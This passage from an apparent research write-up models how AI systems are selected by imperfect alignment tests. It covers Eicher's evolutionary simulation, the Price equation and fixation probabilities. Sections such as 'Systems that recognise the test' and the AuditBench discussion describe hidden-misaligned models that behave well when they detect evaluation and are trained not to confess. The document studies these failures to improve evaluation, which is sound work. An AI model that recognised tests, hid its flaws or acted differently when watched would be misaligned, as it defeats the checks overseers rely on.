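Eicher's later versions draw beliefs from three clusters instead of a single bell-shaped distribution. Benign beliefs average 0.7 in both value and score, neutral beliefs average 0.1 in value and 0.2 in score, and deceptive beliefs average −0.7 in value and 0.7 in score. Because the benign and deceptive clusters have the same average score, the test can't distinguish a typical benign belief from a typical deceptive one. If the clusters are equally common, the correlation between score and value across their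 centres is about −0.08. The test still screens out neutral beliefs, but this does little to raise the average value. In these versions, the share of beliefs in the deceptive cluster replaces ρ as the main setting.

### Systems that recognise the test

In the first three representations, each trait has a fixed effect on the score. A fourth instead gives the system a rule, such as "behave well if this looks like a test, and otherwise pursue another goal". Digital organisms have evolved to recognise a test, but most simulations of AI testing omit this possibility.

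*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a general form of the rule, in which a model has a hidden switch. The model behaves harmfully when the switch is on and exactly like a safe model otherwise. The inputs that turn the switch on are rare in testing but common in real use. If they make up a fraction ε of test inputs, an evaluator who draws inputs at random needs 1/ε of them on average to find one. If ε is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing the switch, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000 inputs.

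The switch can happen without the system being aware of a test. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers rarely tested a self-driving car in snow, and a customer lives in a snowy region. The mathematics is the same as for a system that detects tests, but the remedy differs. The car's makers can test it in snow, whereas a system that looks for signs of a test could keep behaving well in the new test conditions.

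Srivastava's limits assume that the evaluator sees only outputs and that the model reveals nothing while the switch is off, so they describe a worst case. An evaluator who can inspect the model's internal workings may do better.

A simulation could include this behaviour by giving each system a heritable probability r of recognising a test question. If a misaligned system scores 0.9 on questions it recognises and −0.5 on the others, its average score is positive once it recognises more than about 36% of the questions. If the evaluator then makes the test look more like real use, r and the scores of such systems fall until selection favours systems that can recognise the new test. A simulation that gives each system a fixed score and value cannot reproduce this response. However, the modeller would also have to guess how r mutates and whether more capable systems have a higher r.

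### How a test can be wrong

A correlation of 0.5 can result from very different kinds of error, and each needs different treatment in a simulation.

Random noise changes every time the evaluator runs the test, so averaging repeated runs reduces it. If the score equals the true value plus fresh normal noise, and a single test has a ρ of 0.5, the average of nine tests has a ρ of about 0.87.

Averaging over versions of a test does not remove a blind spot they all share. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. Two independent tests that each pass 10% of misaligned systems would together pass only 1%. But if both pass the same 10%, the second test catches none that the first missed. Eicher's deceptive beliefs are blind spots of this kind.

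A fixed false pass rate specifies how often misaligned systems pass the test but not why they pass, so the modeller must also decide whether copies of such a system inherit its pass.

Finally, error can grow as developers optimise for the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this with reward models, which are AI models that score answers in place of human judges. One reward model served as the true judge, and others served as imperfect proxies for it. As the researchers optimised answers for a proxy's score, the true judge's score first rose and then fell. They think this happened mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

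In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers and recorded the highest true score each proxy could reach. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. A simulation with a constant ρ has no such ceiling, because mutation can keep supplying higher scores and every rise in score brings the same expected rise in value.

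### Why normal error makes stricter selection look safe

In the correlated normal distribution, if true values and test scores both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, systems with test score a have an average true value of ρ × a. This average therefore rises in a straight line with the score whenever ρ is positive. Even at ρ = 0.1, systems that score 3 are better on average than systems that score 2.

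The share of harmful systems also falls as scores rise. At ρ = 0.5, 28% of systems that score 1 have a negative true value, compared with 12% of those that score 2 and 4% of those that score 3. The choice of distribution therefore guarantees that raising the pass mark in such a simulation will help.

Gao and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for a proxy score equal to the true reward plus independent normal noise. Under this formula, the average true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. It did fall in their experiments, so such noise could not fully explain their results.

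Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the reassuring result does not require the error to be independent of the true value. They studied the case where the two are jointly normal and may be correlated, and the true value varies more than the error. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and true value among the systems above it shrinks towards zero, but the average true value of those systems keeps rising. They call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

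A test with a ρ of 0.8 across all systems has a correlation of only about 0.48 among the top 10% of scorers. An evaluator who studied only those systems might conclude that the test was poor, even though it had selected them well.

### When extreme errors remove the gain

The results change if the test is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. Suppose one in 10,000 systems has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score regardless of its true value, and every other system's score equals its true value. The table compares this test with one whose errors are normally distributed with the same variance. In both cases, the true value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is 0.995.

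| Pass mark | Average true value of passing systems, normal error | Average true value of passing systems, rare large error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 4.19 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 5.14 | 0.01 |

With a pass mark of 3, far more systems pass on merit than because of the flaw. With a pass mark of 5, so few systems are good enough to pass on merit that almost every system that passes has the flaw, and the average value of the systems that pass is close to that of the whole population. The correlation can't be used to detect this problem, because it is almost perfect and identical for the two tests.

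Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a large number shrinks more slowly than exponentially as that number grows, so extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In one theorem, the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, which has sufficiently thinner tails. As the pass mark rises without limit, the average true value of the systems that pass returns to the population average. In a companion theorem, the error is also independent but has very thin tails, as normal error does. If true value has no upper limit, this average then grows without limit as the pass mark rises.

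In both cases a system needs an exceptional value or an exceptional error to reach an extreme score, and whichever has the heavier tail accounts for nearly all the top scores. Truly heavy-tailed error has no maximum size, but the flaw in the table has a fixed size, so true value would start to matter again at pass marks above about 10.

With an imperfect test, selection can do harm as well as lose its benefit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the flaw in the table also lowered true value by 2 points, the average at a pass mark of 5 would be about −2. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a smoother example in which large errors tend to accompany low values, and stricter selection drives the goal towards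 its minimum.

Thin tails do not guarantee safety either, if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the test is exact for very good and very bad systems but noisy for those in the middle, with true values between −1 and 1. The noise is normal and averages zero for every system. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the top scorers tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because the best of the middle systems need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their point still holds, since stricter selection brings no further gain.

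Kwa and colleagues also examined two real reward models, mainly by using them to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the results looked thin-tailed, and a search for texts with extreme scores found nothing large enough to cause the catastrophic outcome. But they could not search every possible text, and they think real errors probably depend on true value. They suggest this dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

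*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which a highly capable AI system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective causes catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results, much as a pass mark of 3 gives the best result for the flawed test in the table. A simulation can find such an optimum only if its test can make this kind of error.

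### Estimating the correlation for a real test

A modeller can set ρ to any number, but measuring it for a real test requires systems whose true value someone already knows. Researchers can create them by training models to have specific hidden flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, all made from one base model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

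An AI agent then questioned each model, using auditing tools, and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. For the same 14 behaviours, the success rate depended heavily on how the model had acquired its flaw. It averaged 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. If a missed flaw counts as a pass, the false pass rates were 49% and 78%.

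Detection also varied by behaviour. The agent, using ordinary chat alone, identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. A simulation with a single false pass rate would hide this difference, which matters because selection would spread the flaws with the highest pass rates.

These figures are not enough to calculate ρ. A test that fails every system has a false pass rate of zero but no correlation with value, so we also need to know how often good systems pass. All 56 models had a planted flaw, and the agent knew to look for one. A better experiment for estimating ρ would mix unflawed models with models whose flaws vary in severity, hide which is which from the evaluator, and compare the test scores with the known severity.

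Even a careful estimate of ρ may not transfer to real systems, partly because a correlation depends on how much the systems differ. Suppose a test has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the planted flaws give true value a standard deviation of 2, the measured ρ is 0.89. If the candidates for release are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same test has a ρ of only 0.45. Reporting the size of the error along with ρ would let a modeller correct for this.

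Planted flaws may also differ in kind from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may leave traces that make the flaws easier to find than misalignment that emerges more diffusely. Their main results use one base model, and they do not know which of their training methods best represents future systems. On the hardest group of models, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, although several of those tools helped on easier groups.

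Researchers measure ρ on models that the test has not yet filtered, but every parent in the simulation from the second generation onwards has passed it. The remaining flaws are disproportionately ones the test misses, so the measured false pass rate will understate how often models with these flaws pass. An estimate from planted flaws can therefore set a simulation's starting conditions, but researchers would have to repeat the measurement on descendants of models that passed to learn how accurate the test remains.

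## Setting the rules of selection and predicting the outcome by hand

Besides a starting population and a test, a simulation needs a population size, a mutation rate, a source of mutations and a rule that sets how many copies each system gets based on its score. In simple cases, a modeller can predict the outcome with a few lines of arithmetic before running the program, then check the program's results against that prediction.

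Suppose 90% of the systems at the start are aligned, 9% are openly misaligned and 1% are hidden misaligned variants. Aligned systems pass the test 95% of the time and openly misaligned ones 10% of the time. The long-run result depends on how often the hidden variants pass.

### Selection with a pass mark

The simplest rule is a pass mark. Systems that fail leave no offspring, and the developer copies each passing system equally often until the population returns to its original size. A type's fitness is then proportional to its pass rate.

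Suppose first that hidden variants pass 95% of the time, as aligned systems do. Out of 10,000 systems, 8,550 of the 9,000 aligned ones pass, along with 90 of the 900 openly misaligned ones and 95 of the 100 hidden ones. One round cuts the openly misaligned share from 9% to 1%, and after three rounds it is about 0.01%. The hidden share rises from 1% to 1.1% and stays there, because the ratio of hidden variants to aligned systems remains 1 to 90.

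Now suppose hidden variants pass 99% of the time. This could happen if aligned systems sometimes lose marks for admitting mistakes. Each round then multiplies the odds of hidden against aligned systems by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.042, which is an advantage of 4.2%. The odds start at 1 to 90, so after t generations they are

(1/90) × (0.99/0.95)^t

After 10 generations the hidden share is still about 1.7%. The two types become equally common when the second factor reaches 90, which takes ln(90) ÷ ln(0.99/0.95), or about 109 generations.

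A pass mark can also be relative, as when a developer always keeps the top tenth of systems. Selection under a fixed mark stops once every system passes reliably, but this developer still rejects nine in ten however good the systems have become, so small differences in score continue to matter.

### Graded selection and the softmax rule

Under graded selection, a higher score brings more offspring even among systems that would all pass. Eicher uses the softmax rule, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

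p_i = e^(βF_i) ÷ Σ e^(βF_j)

Here F_i is the test score of system i, β is the selection strength, and the sum runs over the whole population. The program fills each place in the next generation by a separate random draw, in which system i has probability p_i of being the parent. In a population of N systems, it therefore leaves N × p_i offspring on average. (Eicher's code first subtracts the highest score from all the others. This keeps the exponentials small and doesn't affect the probabilities.)

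If one system scores Δ higher than another, the rule gives it e^(βΔ) times as many expected offspring. A lead of 0.1 gives 1.65 times as many at β = 5 and 4.48 times as many at β = 15. If the hidden variants in the example led aligned systems by 0.1, they would become as common as aligned systems in 9 generations at β = 5 and in 3 at β = 15. The 4.2% advantage from the pass rates corresponds to a lead of only 0.008 at β = 5.

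The next table shows how many offspring each of the five systems from the first section leaves on average under a pass mark of zero and under three softmax rules. The average true value starts at 0.04.

| System | Test score | True value | Pass mark | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 0.91 |
| B (hidden) | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 3.01 | 4.09 |
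| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| E | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average true value afterwards | | | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

The pass mark gives the best result here because it ignores B's small lead over A. Ignoring differences between top scorers helps when those differences are misleading. Strong graded selection gives the worst result because B's lead outweighs everything else the test has measured. If A and B swapped scores, β = 15 would give the highest average value instead.

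The softmax rule responds to differences in score, so the strength of selection depends on both β and the spread of scores. A β of 5 on scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 selects as strongly as a β of 0.5 on scores with a standard deviation of 1. Modellers can compare selection strength across simulations by multiplying β by the standard deviation of the scores. Without mutation, this product shrinks during a run as the population becomes more uniform.

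### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who later took up evolutionary theory, derived an equation that divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The variable z can be any number assigned to each system, including one that the evaluator never sees. A system's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Δz is the average z of a system's offspring minus the system's own z. Cov means covariance, which is positive if fitter systems tend to have a higher z, and E means the average over the parents. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

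The derivation takes three steps:

1. Each parent counts in the next generation in proportion to its offspring, so the new average is the average of w × (z + Δz).
2. Subtracting the old average of z leaves the average of wz minus the average of z, plus the average of wΔz.
3. Because w averages 1 by definition, the first two quantities together are the covariance of w and z.

If offspring are exact copies, Δz is zero and the transmission term disappears. True value can then change only through its covariance with fitness.

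In the three-type example, aligned systems have a true value of 1 and both kinds of misaligned system have a true value of −1. The average true value at the start is 0.80. If hidden variants pass at a rate of 0.99, the average pass rate is 0.874. Each type's relative fitness is its pass rate divided by this average.

| Type | Share | Relative fitness (w) | True value (v) | Share × w × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
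| Aligned | 0.90 | 1.087 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Openly misaligned | 0.09 | 0.114 | −1 | −0.010 |
| Hidden misaligned | 0.01 | 1.133 | −1 | −0.011 |

The last column adds up to 0.957. Subtracting 0.80 gives a covariance of 0.157, which is how much the average true value rises in the first generation. Nearly all of this gain comes from removing openly misaligned systems. Once they are gone, fitness differs only between aligned systems and hidden variants, and the hidden variants are fitter.

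| Generation | Hidden share | Average pass rate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 87.4% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 95.1% | 0.97 |
| 50 | 8.0% | 95.3% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 40.7% | 96.6% | 0.19 |
| 150 | 84.4% | 98.4% | −0.69 |

True value peaks in generation 3 and then falls, while the pass rate never falls. Harris derives the second result from the Price equation by setting z equal to fitness, which here is the pass rate. Without mutation, average fitness then rises each generation by its variance divided by its average. Variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. This is a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the statistician R. A. Fisher stated in 1930. A rising pass rate therefore follows from the selection rule alone and is not evidence that the systems are improving.

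The selection term also equals the variance in z multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits fitness against z. Selection therefore stops changing true value if test scores don't depend on it, which makes the slope zero, or if all systems have the same true value, which makes the variance zero. The formula is exact even if a straight line fits badly. Gardner points out that critics often miss this and assume the equation works only for simple additive effects.

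Some critics also regard the equation as empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and makes no predictions by itself, but answers that a child learning football does need to know how a game is won. For a modeller, the equation is mainly useful after a run, when it can show how much of a fall in true value came from selection and how much from mutation. To predict the fall, the modeller has to supply pass rates and mutation rates, as in the example.

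The Price equation also covers processes that few people would call evolution. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives the main methods of training neural networks from the equation. If a population's variation shrinks until only one set of parameters remains, the slope of fitness across the population becomes the gradient at a single point, which is what gradient descent follows. So a training process can obey the Price equation without containing a population or competing variants.

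### Predicting the gain in true value from the gain in score

The Price equation gives a simple prediction for the correlated normal distribution described in the previous section. In that distribution, the average true value of systems with a given score lies on a straight line, with a slope of ρ times the standard deviation of value divided by the standard deviation of score. Selection depends only on the score, so the covariance of fitness with value is this slope times the covariance of fitness with score. Without mutation,

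expected gain in value = ρ × (σᵥ ÷ σₐ) × gain in score

If scores and true values have equal spreads, the expected gain in value is ρ times the gain in score. For example, if selection raises the average score by 0.4 and ρ is 0.5, the average true value should rise by 0.2. The selection rule affects only the size of the gain in score, so the same formula applies to pass marks and softmax. It also holds over many generations, because exact copying leaves each system's score and value unchanged.

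The prediction is an average over many runs, and individual runs can differ from it widely. Suppose 300 systems have scores and true values that both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.9. If the system with that score takes over and ρ is 0.5, the final true value averages 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so about 5% of runs end with a harmful system in every place. At a ρ of 0.2, about 28% do. Better copying rules can't prevent this, because the outcome depends on which system happened to score highest at the start, and without mutation no later system can score higher.

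In the three-type example, the relationship between pass rate and true value isn't a straight line. Their correlation in the starting population is 0.94, which would produce large and lasting gains in a correlated normal population. Here, true value eventually falls to −1, because the correlation comes almost entirely from openly misaligned systems. Once they are gone, the correlation among the remaining systems is −1. A modeller who measured only the starting correlation would predict the wrong direction of change.

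### Adding mutation

Mutation adds the transmission term. Harris describes the standard model, in which a table Q lists the probability that a parent of each type has offspring of each other type. To calculate the next generation, the modeller multiplies the number of systems of each type by that type's fitness, then redistributes the offspring according to Q.

Suppose that in each generation 10% of the offspring of openly misaligned systems turn into hidden variants. For example, further training might remove the visible symptom of a fault but not the fault. This mutation matters little, because openly misaligned systems disappear within a few generations and leave few offspring to mutate. Over the whole run, it has the same effect as starting with 1.1% hidden variants instead of 1%.

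Mutation has a more lasting effect if something keeps producing openly misaligned systems. The table adds two cases. In one, 1% of the offspring of aligned and hidden systems become openly misaligned in each generation. In the other, 1% of the offspring of aligned systems become hidden variants directly.

| Hidden pass rate | Mutation in each generation | Hidden share after 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Generations to parity with aligned |
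|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Never |
| 0.95 | 10% of open become hidden | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | Never |
| 0.95 | The same, and 1% of aligned and hidden become open | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.3% | About 5,700 |
| 0.95 | 1% of aligned become hidden | 10.6% | 40.2% | 63.8% | 68 |
| 0.99 | None | 1.7% | 8.0% | 40.7% | 109 |
| 0.99 | 10% of open become hidden | 1.8% | 8.8% | 43.0% | 107 |
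| 0.99 | The same, and 1% of aligned and hidden become open | 1.9% | 10.2% | 47.7% | 102 |

With equal pass rates, the hidden share is constant, but a steady supply of openly misaligned systems makes it rise slowly. Reaching parity still takes thousands of generations, because the test removes most of the openly misaligned systems before they can mutate again. Direct mutation from aligned to hidden bypasses the test entirely, and at a rate of 1% it produces parity sooner than a 4.2% advantage in copying does. With direct mutation, the selection term in the Price equation is zero once the openly misaligned systems are gone, but the transmission term lowers the average true value by about 0.02 in a generation.

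The result also depends on what the developer does with systems that fail. In the table, these systems leave no offspring. Suppose instead that the developer tries to repair the openly misaligned ones, that a tenth of the repairs only hide the fault, and that the developer discards the rest. The first round then adds 81 hidden variants per 10,000 systems to the 99 that passed. With a hidden pass rate of 0.99 and no other mutation, parity comes after about 93 generations instead of 109. Most openly misaligned systems fail the test, so repair exposes far more of them to mutation than copying does.

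Mutation can also work against hidden variants. If modification made about 4% of their offspring openly misaligned while leaving the offspring of aligned systems unchanged, these losses would cancel the hidden variants' higher pass rate. Harris describes the general effect, called "survival of the flattest", in which a type with high fitness can lose to one with lower fitness if small changes ruin its offspring more often. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this. With mutation, average fitness also no longer has to rise. Nobody knows whether hidden misalignment in real models is more or less fragile under further training than alignment, so a modeller should try both assumptions.

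If there are finitely many types and mutation can eventually turn any type into any other, the population settles into a mix that depends on the fitnesses and mutation rates but not on the starting shares. Without mutation, a type that is absent at the start can never appear.

Modellers must also say what a mutation rate applies to. *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier draft of Eicher's paper, lists a population of 300 systems with 50 beliefs each and a mutation rate of 0.01. The rate applies to each belief, so about 40% of offspring differ from their parent in at least one belief. The program picks each replacement at random from the other beliefs in a pool of 3,000. Harmful mutations are therefore as common as harmful beliefs in the pool, whereas the changes on Hugging Face are directed. If AI systems design their successors, variation comes from a third source.

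### Adding chance

These predictions all assume a very large population. A simulation with 300 systems draws parents at random, so a hidden variant with a higher pass rate can still die out through drift. Eicher fills each place in the next generation by a separate draw, as in biologists' Wright–Fisher model.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a formula for the probability that a variant eventually takes over. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, give the version for organisms with a single parent, which also suits copied AI systems. For a variant that starts as one copy in a population of N,

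probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the variant's fitness advantage, 0.042 in the example. If s is zero, the variant is *neutral* and the probability is 1/N, because every system is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population.

| One variant's fitness compared with the rest | Population of 20 | Population of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% higher | 10% | 8% |
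| Equal | 5% | 0.3% |
| 4.2% lower | 2% | About one in a trillion |

Even with a 4.2% advantage, a single hidden variant disappears in more than 90% of runs. Population size has little effect on its chance of taking over, but a large effect on how much that chance depends on the test. In a population of 300, the advantage makes fixation 24 times as likely as for a neutral variant. In a population of 20, it only doubles the probability, and a variant that scores worse than its competitors still reaches fixation 2% of the time. Selection dominates only if population size times advantage (N × s) is well above 1, and this product is 12.6 in the larger population and 0.84 in the smaller one.

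If 1% of a population of 300 are hidden variants, the simulation starts with three copies. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the formula for any starting share p, in which the numerator becomes 1 − e^(−2Nsp). Three copies with a 4.2% advantage, competing only against aligned systems, take over in about 22% of runs. A modeller who ran the simulation once would therefore probably see the hidden variants die out and might conclude that the test had worked. A population of 10,000 would start with 100 copies, which take over in more than 99.9% of runs, and the earlier calculation of about 109 generations to parity becomes a good approximation.

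Kimura's formula is an approximation for large populations and small advantages. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) reports that for an advantage of 10% in a population of 1,000, the formula gives 18.1% and the exact probability is 17.6%. The error is smaller for smaller advantages, so it barely affects the 8% in the table.

The way the program replaces systems matters more. In the Moran process, which replaces one system at a time, the same variant has a 4% chance of fixation in a population of 300. Servajean and Bitbol explain that the roughly twofold difference arises because the two population models produce different amounts of random variation in the number of offspring. Bürger shows that if the variance in offspring number is five times the average, the fixation probability for a variant with a 10% advantage drops from 18.1%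 to 3.9%. Under the same conditions, the variant with a 4.2% advantage would take over in fewer than 2% of runs instead of 8%. Among public AI models, a few popular ones have many direct descendants and most have none. If popularity is partly luck, drift will be stronger than one would expect from the number of models.

Kimura also considered an advantage that varies from one generation to the next, as it might if the evaluator kept changing the test. Such variation can eliminate a variant that has an advantage on average, even from a very large population. In one of Kimura's cases, where the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, a variant that starts at 1% of the population has only about a 3% chance of taking over.

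If mutation is rare, the modeller can also predict how often new hidden variants take over by multiplying the number that arise per generation by the probability that each one takes over. If one in 10,000 offspring is a new hidden variant with a 4.2% advantage, one would take over about every 410 generations in a population of 300, and about every 5,000 in a population of 20. Neutral variants would take over every 10,000 generations in both populations, because a larger population produces more of them but each is less likely to take over.

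This calculation works only if each mutant either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next appears. Eicher's settings produce about 120 mutated offspring per generation, which means many new variants compete at once and the result can only be found by simulation. Interactions between traits also make the outcome harder to predict. Servajean and Bitbol studied populations in which two changes can be harmful separately but useful together. Larger populations did not always reach higher fitness at first, because drift sometimes helped small ones avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

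### Which inputs decide the outcome

In the three-type example, the pass rate of openly misaligned systems has almost no effect on the long-run result. Raising it from 10% to 50% delays their removal by a few generations, but hidden variants still become as common as aligned systems after about 109 generations. The starting share of hidden variants mainly affects when this happens. If they start at 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes about 165 generations, although in a small population they are also more likely to die out before then.

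The gap in pass rate between hidden variants and aligned systems matters much more. If hidden variants pass 97% of the time instead of 99%, parity takes 216 generations, and if they pass less often than aligned systems, selection works against them. Under the softmax rule, β multiplies this gap, so stronger selection makes the higher-scoring type spread faster but doesn't change which type scores higher. The other decisive input is how often aligned systems produce hidden variants compared with how often hidden variants produce aligned systems, since a small difference between these rates can outweigh the effect of the test. Population size determines how closely a single run follows these predictions.

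A modeller's conclusions can depend on how many generations the simulation runs. In the example with a hidden pass rate of 0.99, the test would look successful if the run stopped after 10 generations, with an average true value of 0.97. Aligned systems would still be in the majority after 100 generations, the length listed in Eicher's draft, and only a longer run would show that they were dying out.

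The inputs that matter most are also hard to measure. Even an evaluator who already knew which systems were hidden variants would need about 280 test results from each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between pass rates of 95% and 99%, and in real use the evaluator doesn't know which systems are hidden variants.

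## A published simulation checked step by step

The inputs that matter most are hard to measure in real models, so Eicher's simulation uses assumed values. An earlier draft on Eicher's website lists most of the settings, so a reader can predict many of the published results by hand, and the predictions are close. Without mutation, the simulation does little more than find the best-scoring model in the starting population. Two of its more worrying results about deceptive beliefs also look milder once the reader works out what the starting population contained.

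### Levels 0 to 3

Eicher built the simulation in five levels of increasing complexity, numbered 0 to 4. Levels 0 to 3 keep the test fixed, while Level 4 changes it during a run to try out countermeasures.

| Level | Source of beliefs | What Eicher varies | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correlated normal distribution | ρ or β, one at a time | Exact |
| 1 | Correlated normal distribution | ρ and β together, and the number of questions | Exact |
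| 2 | Benign, neutral and deceptive clusters | The size of the deceptive cluster, and β | Exact |
| 3 | The same three clusters | β, the number of questions, mutation, and how questions activate beliefs | Exact or with mutation |

Each run has a population of 300 models and lasts 100 generations. The program first creates a pool of 3,000 beliefs and gives each model 50 of them at random. The test has 100 questions in the first two levels and 75 in the next two, and each question normally activates a random tenth of the beliefs. Unless Eicher is varying them, β is 5 at every level and ρ is 0.5 in Levels 0 and 1. Eicher repeats most settings 50 times and averages the results. (The Level 2 settings also list a mutation rate of 0.01, but they select exact copying, so the rate presumably has no effect.)

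In the first two levels, ρ matters far more than β. As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the final true value rises from −0.028 to 0.398 and the share of deceptive beliefs falls from 0.347 to 0. A higher β mainly makes the population settle sooner, with scores leveling off almost at once at β = 15 rather than over many generations as at low β.

These true values must be averages per belief, although the formal definition adds up the values of all the beliefs in a model. At ρ = 1 each belief's true value equals its test score, so a sum over 50 beliefs would be around 20.

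### Predicting the result from the starting population

Exact copying never creates a new model, so no later model can beat the best one in the starting population. Predicting the final score therefore only requires an estimate of the highest of 300 starting scores:

1. The score of a single belief has a standard deviation of 1. The average of 50 random beliefs has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14.
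2. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the highest of n draws from a bell curve. On average it lies (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.88 for 300 draws.
3. The best starting model should therefore score about 0.14 × 2.88, or 0.41.
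4. Without mutation, the gain in true value should be ρ times the gain in score, as the Price equation implies for this distribution. At ρ = 0.5 that gives about 0.20.

The questions activate some beliefs more often than others, so scores are slightly more spread out than plain averages of 50 beliefs. Allowing for this raises the predicted score to 0.43. It also lowers the predicted true value to about 0.39 × ρ, because part of the winner's lead now comes from which beliefs the test happens to count most heavily. The table gives the predictions with and without this adjustment as a range.

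| Result | Predicted by hand | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.41 to 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Final true value at ρ = 0 | 0 | −0.028 |
| Final true value at ρ = 0.5, for different values of β | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.174 to 0.227 |
| Final true value at ρ = 1 | 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.398 |
| Final deceptive share at ρ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.347 |
| Final deceptive share at ρ = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining differences are about as large as chance would produce. At ρ = 0.5, the final true value varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.125, so an average over 50 runs is typically off by 0.018. Six such averages, one for each value of β, would usually span about 0.045 even if β had no effect, and the reported averages span 0.053.

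Eicher attributes the changes in runs without mutation mainly to drift. But drift favours no model, so if it were the main cause, the final score would average about zero. A final score of 0.4 is what selection would produce by picking the top scorer. Luck affects how good the winner really is, but most of it comes from how the program assigns beliefs at the start, before any copying.

Drift matters at the lowest β. With β = 1, the best starting model leaves only about 1.5 copies on average in the first generation, and its line dies out by chance in over 40% of runs. Another high scorer then wins, which explains the small dip in final score that the draft reports when selection is very weak. With β = 5, the best model leaves about six copies and its line dies out in fewer than 1% of runs, and with β = 15 it leaves about 50 copies.

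A developer could get the same result by testing 300 models once and releasing the top scorer. The 100 generations spread that model through the population but don't improve it.

The sizes of the gains also depend on the number of beliefs per model, which is arbitrary. With 200 beliefs instead of 50, good and bad beliefs would average out more evenly and the spread of scores would halve. The final score would be about 0.20, and the true value at ρ = 0.5 would be about 0.10. The direction of the effect of ρ is informative, but a figure such as 0.398 doesn't correspond to any quantity in a real model.

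The draft reports that stronger selection seemed to lower the true value slightly at low ρ, which Eicher considers worth studying further. The drop is probably noise. Stronger selection can't lower the expected true value in a correlated normal distribution with a ρ of zero or more, and Eicher used only 25 runs per setting for this comparison, so each average is typically off by about 0.03.

### When deceptive beliefs increase and harm falls

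At ρ = 0, the deceptive share of beliefs rises from 0.25 in the starting population to 0.347 at the end. Although this looks like selection for deception, the test carries no information about value at this setting, so harmful beliefs in general should become neither more nor less common.

The mix of scores changes. The winning model has more beliefs with positive scores than a typical starting model, and half of those extra beliefs are harmful and so count as deceptive. The winner also has fewer harmful beliefs with negative scores, but Eicher's measure doesn't count those beliefs.

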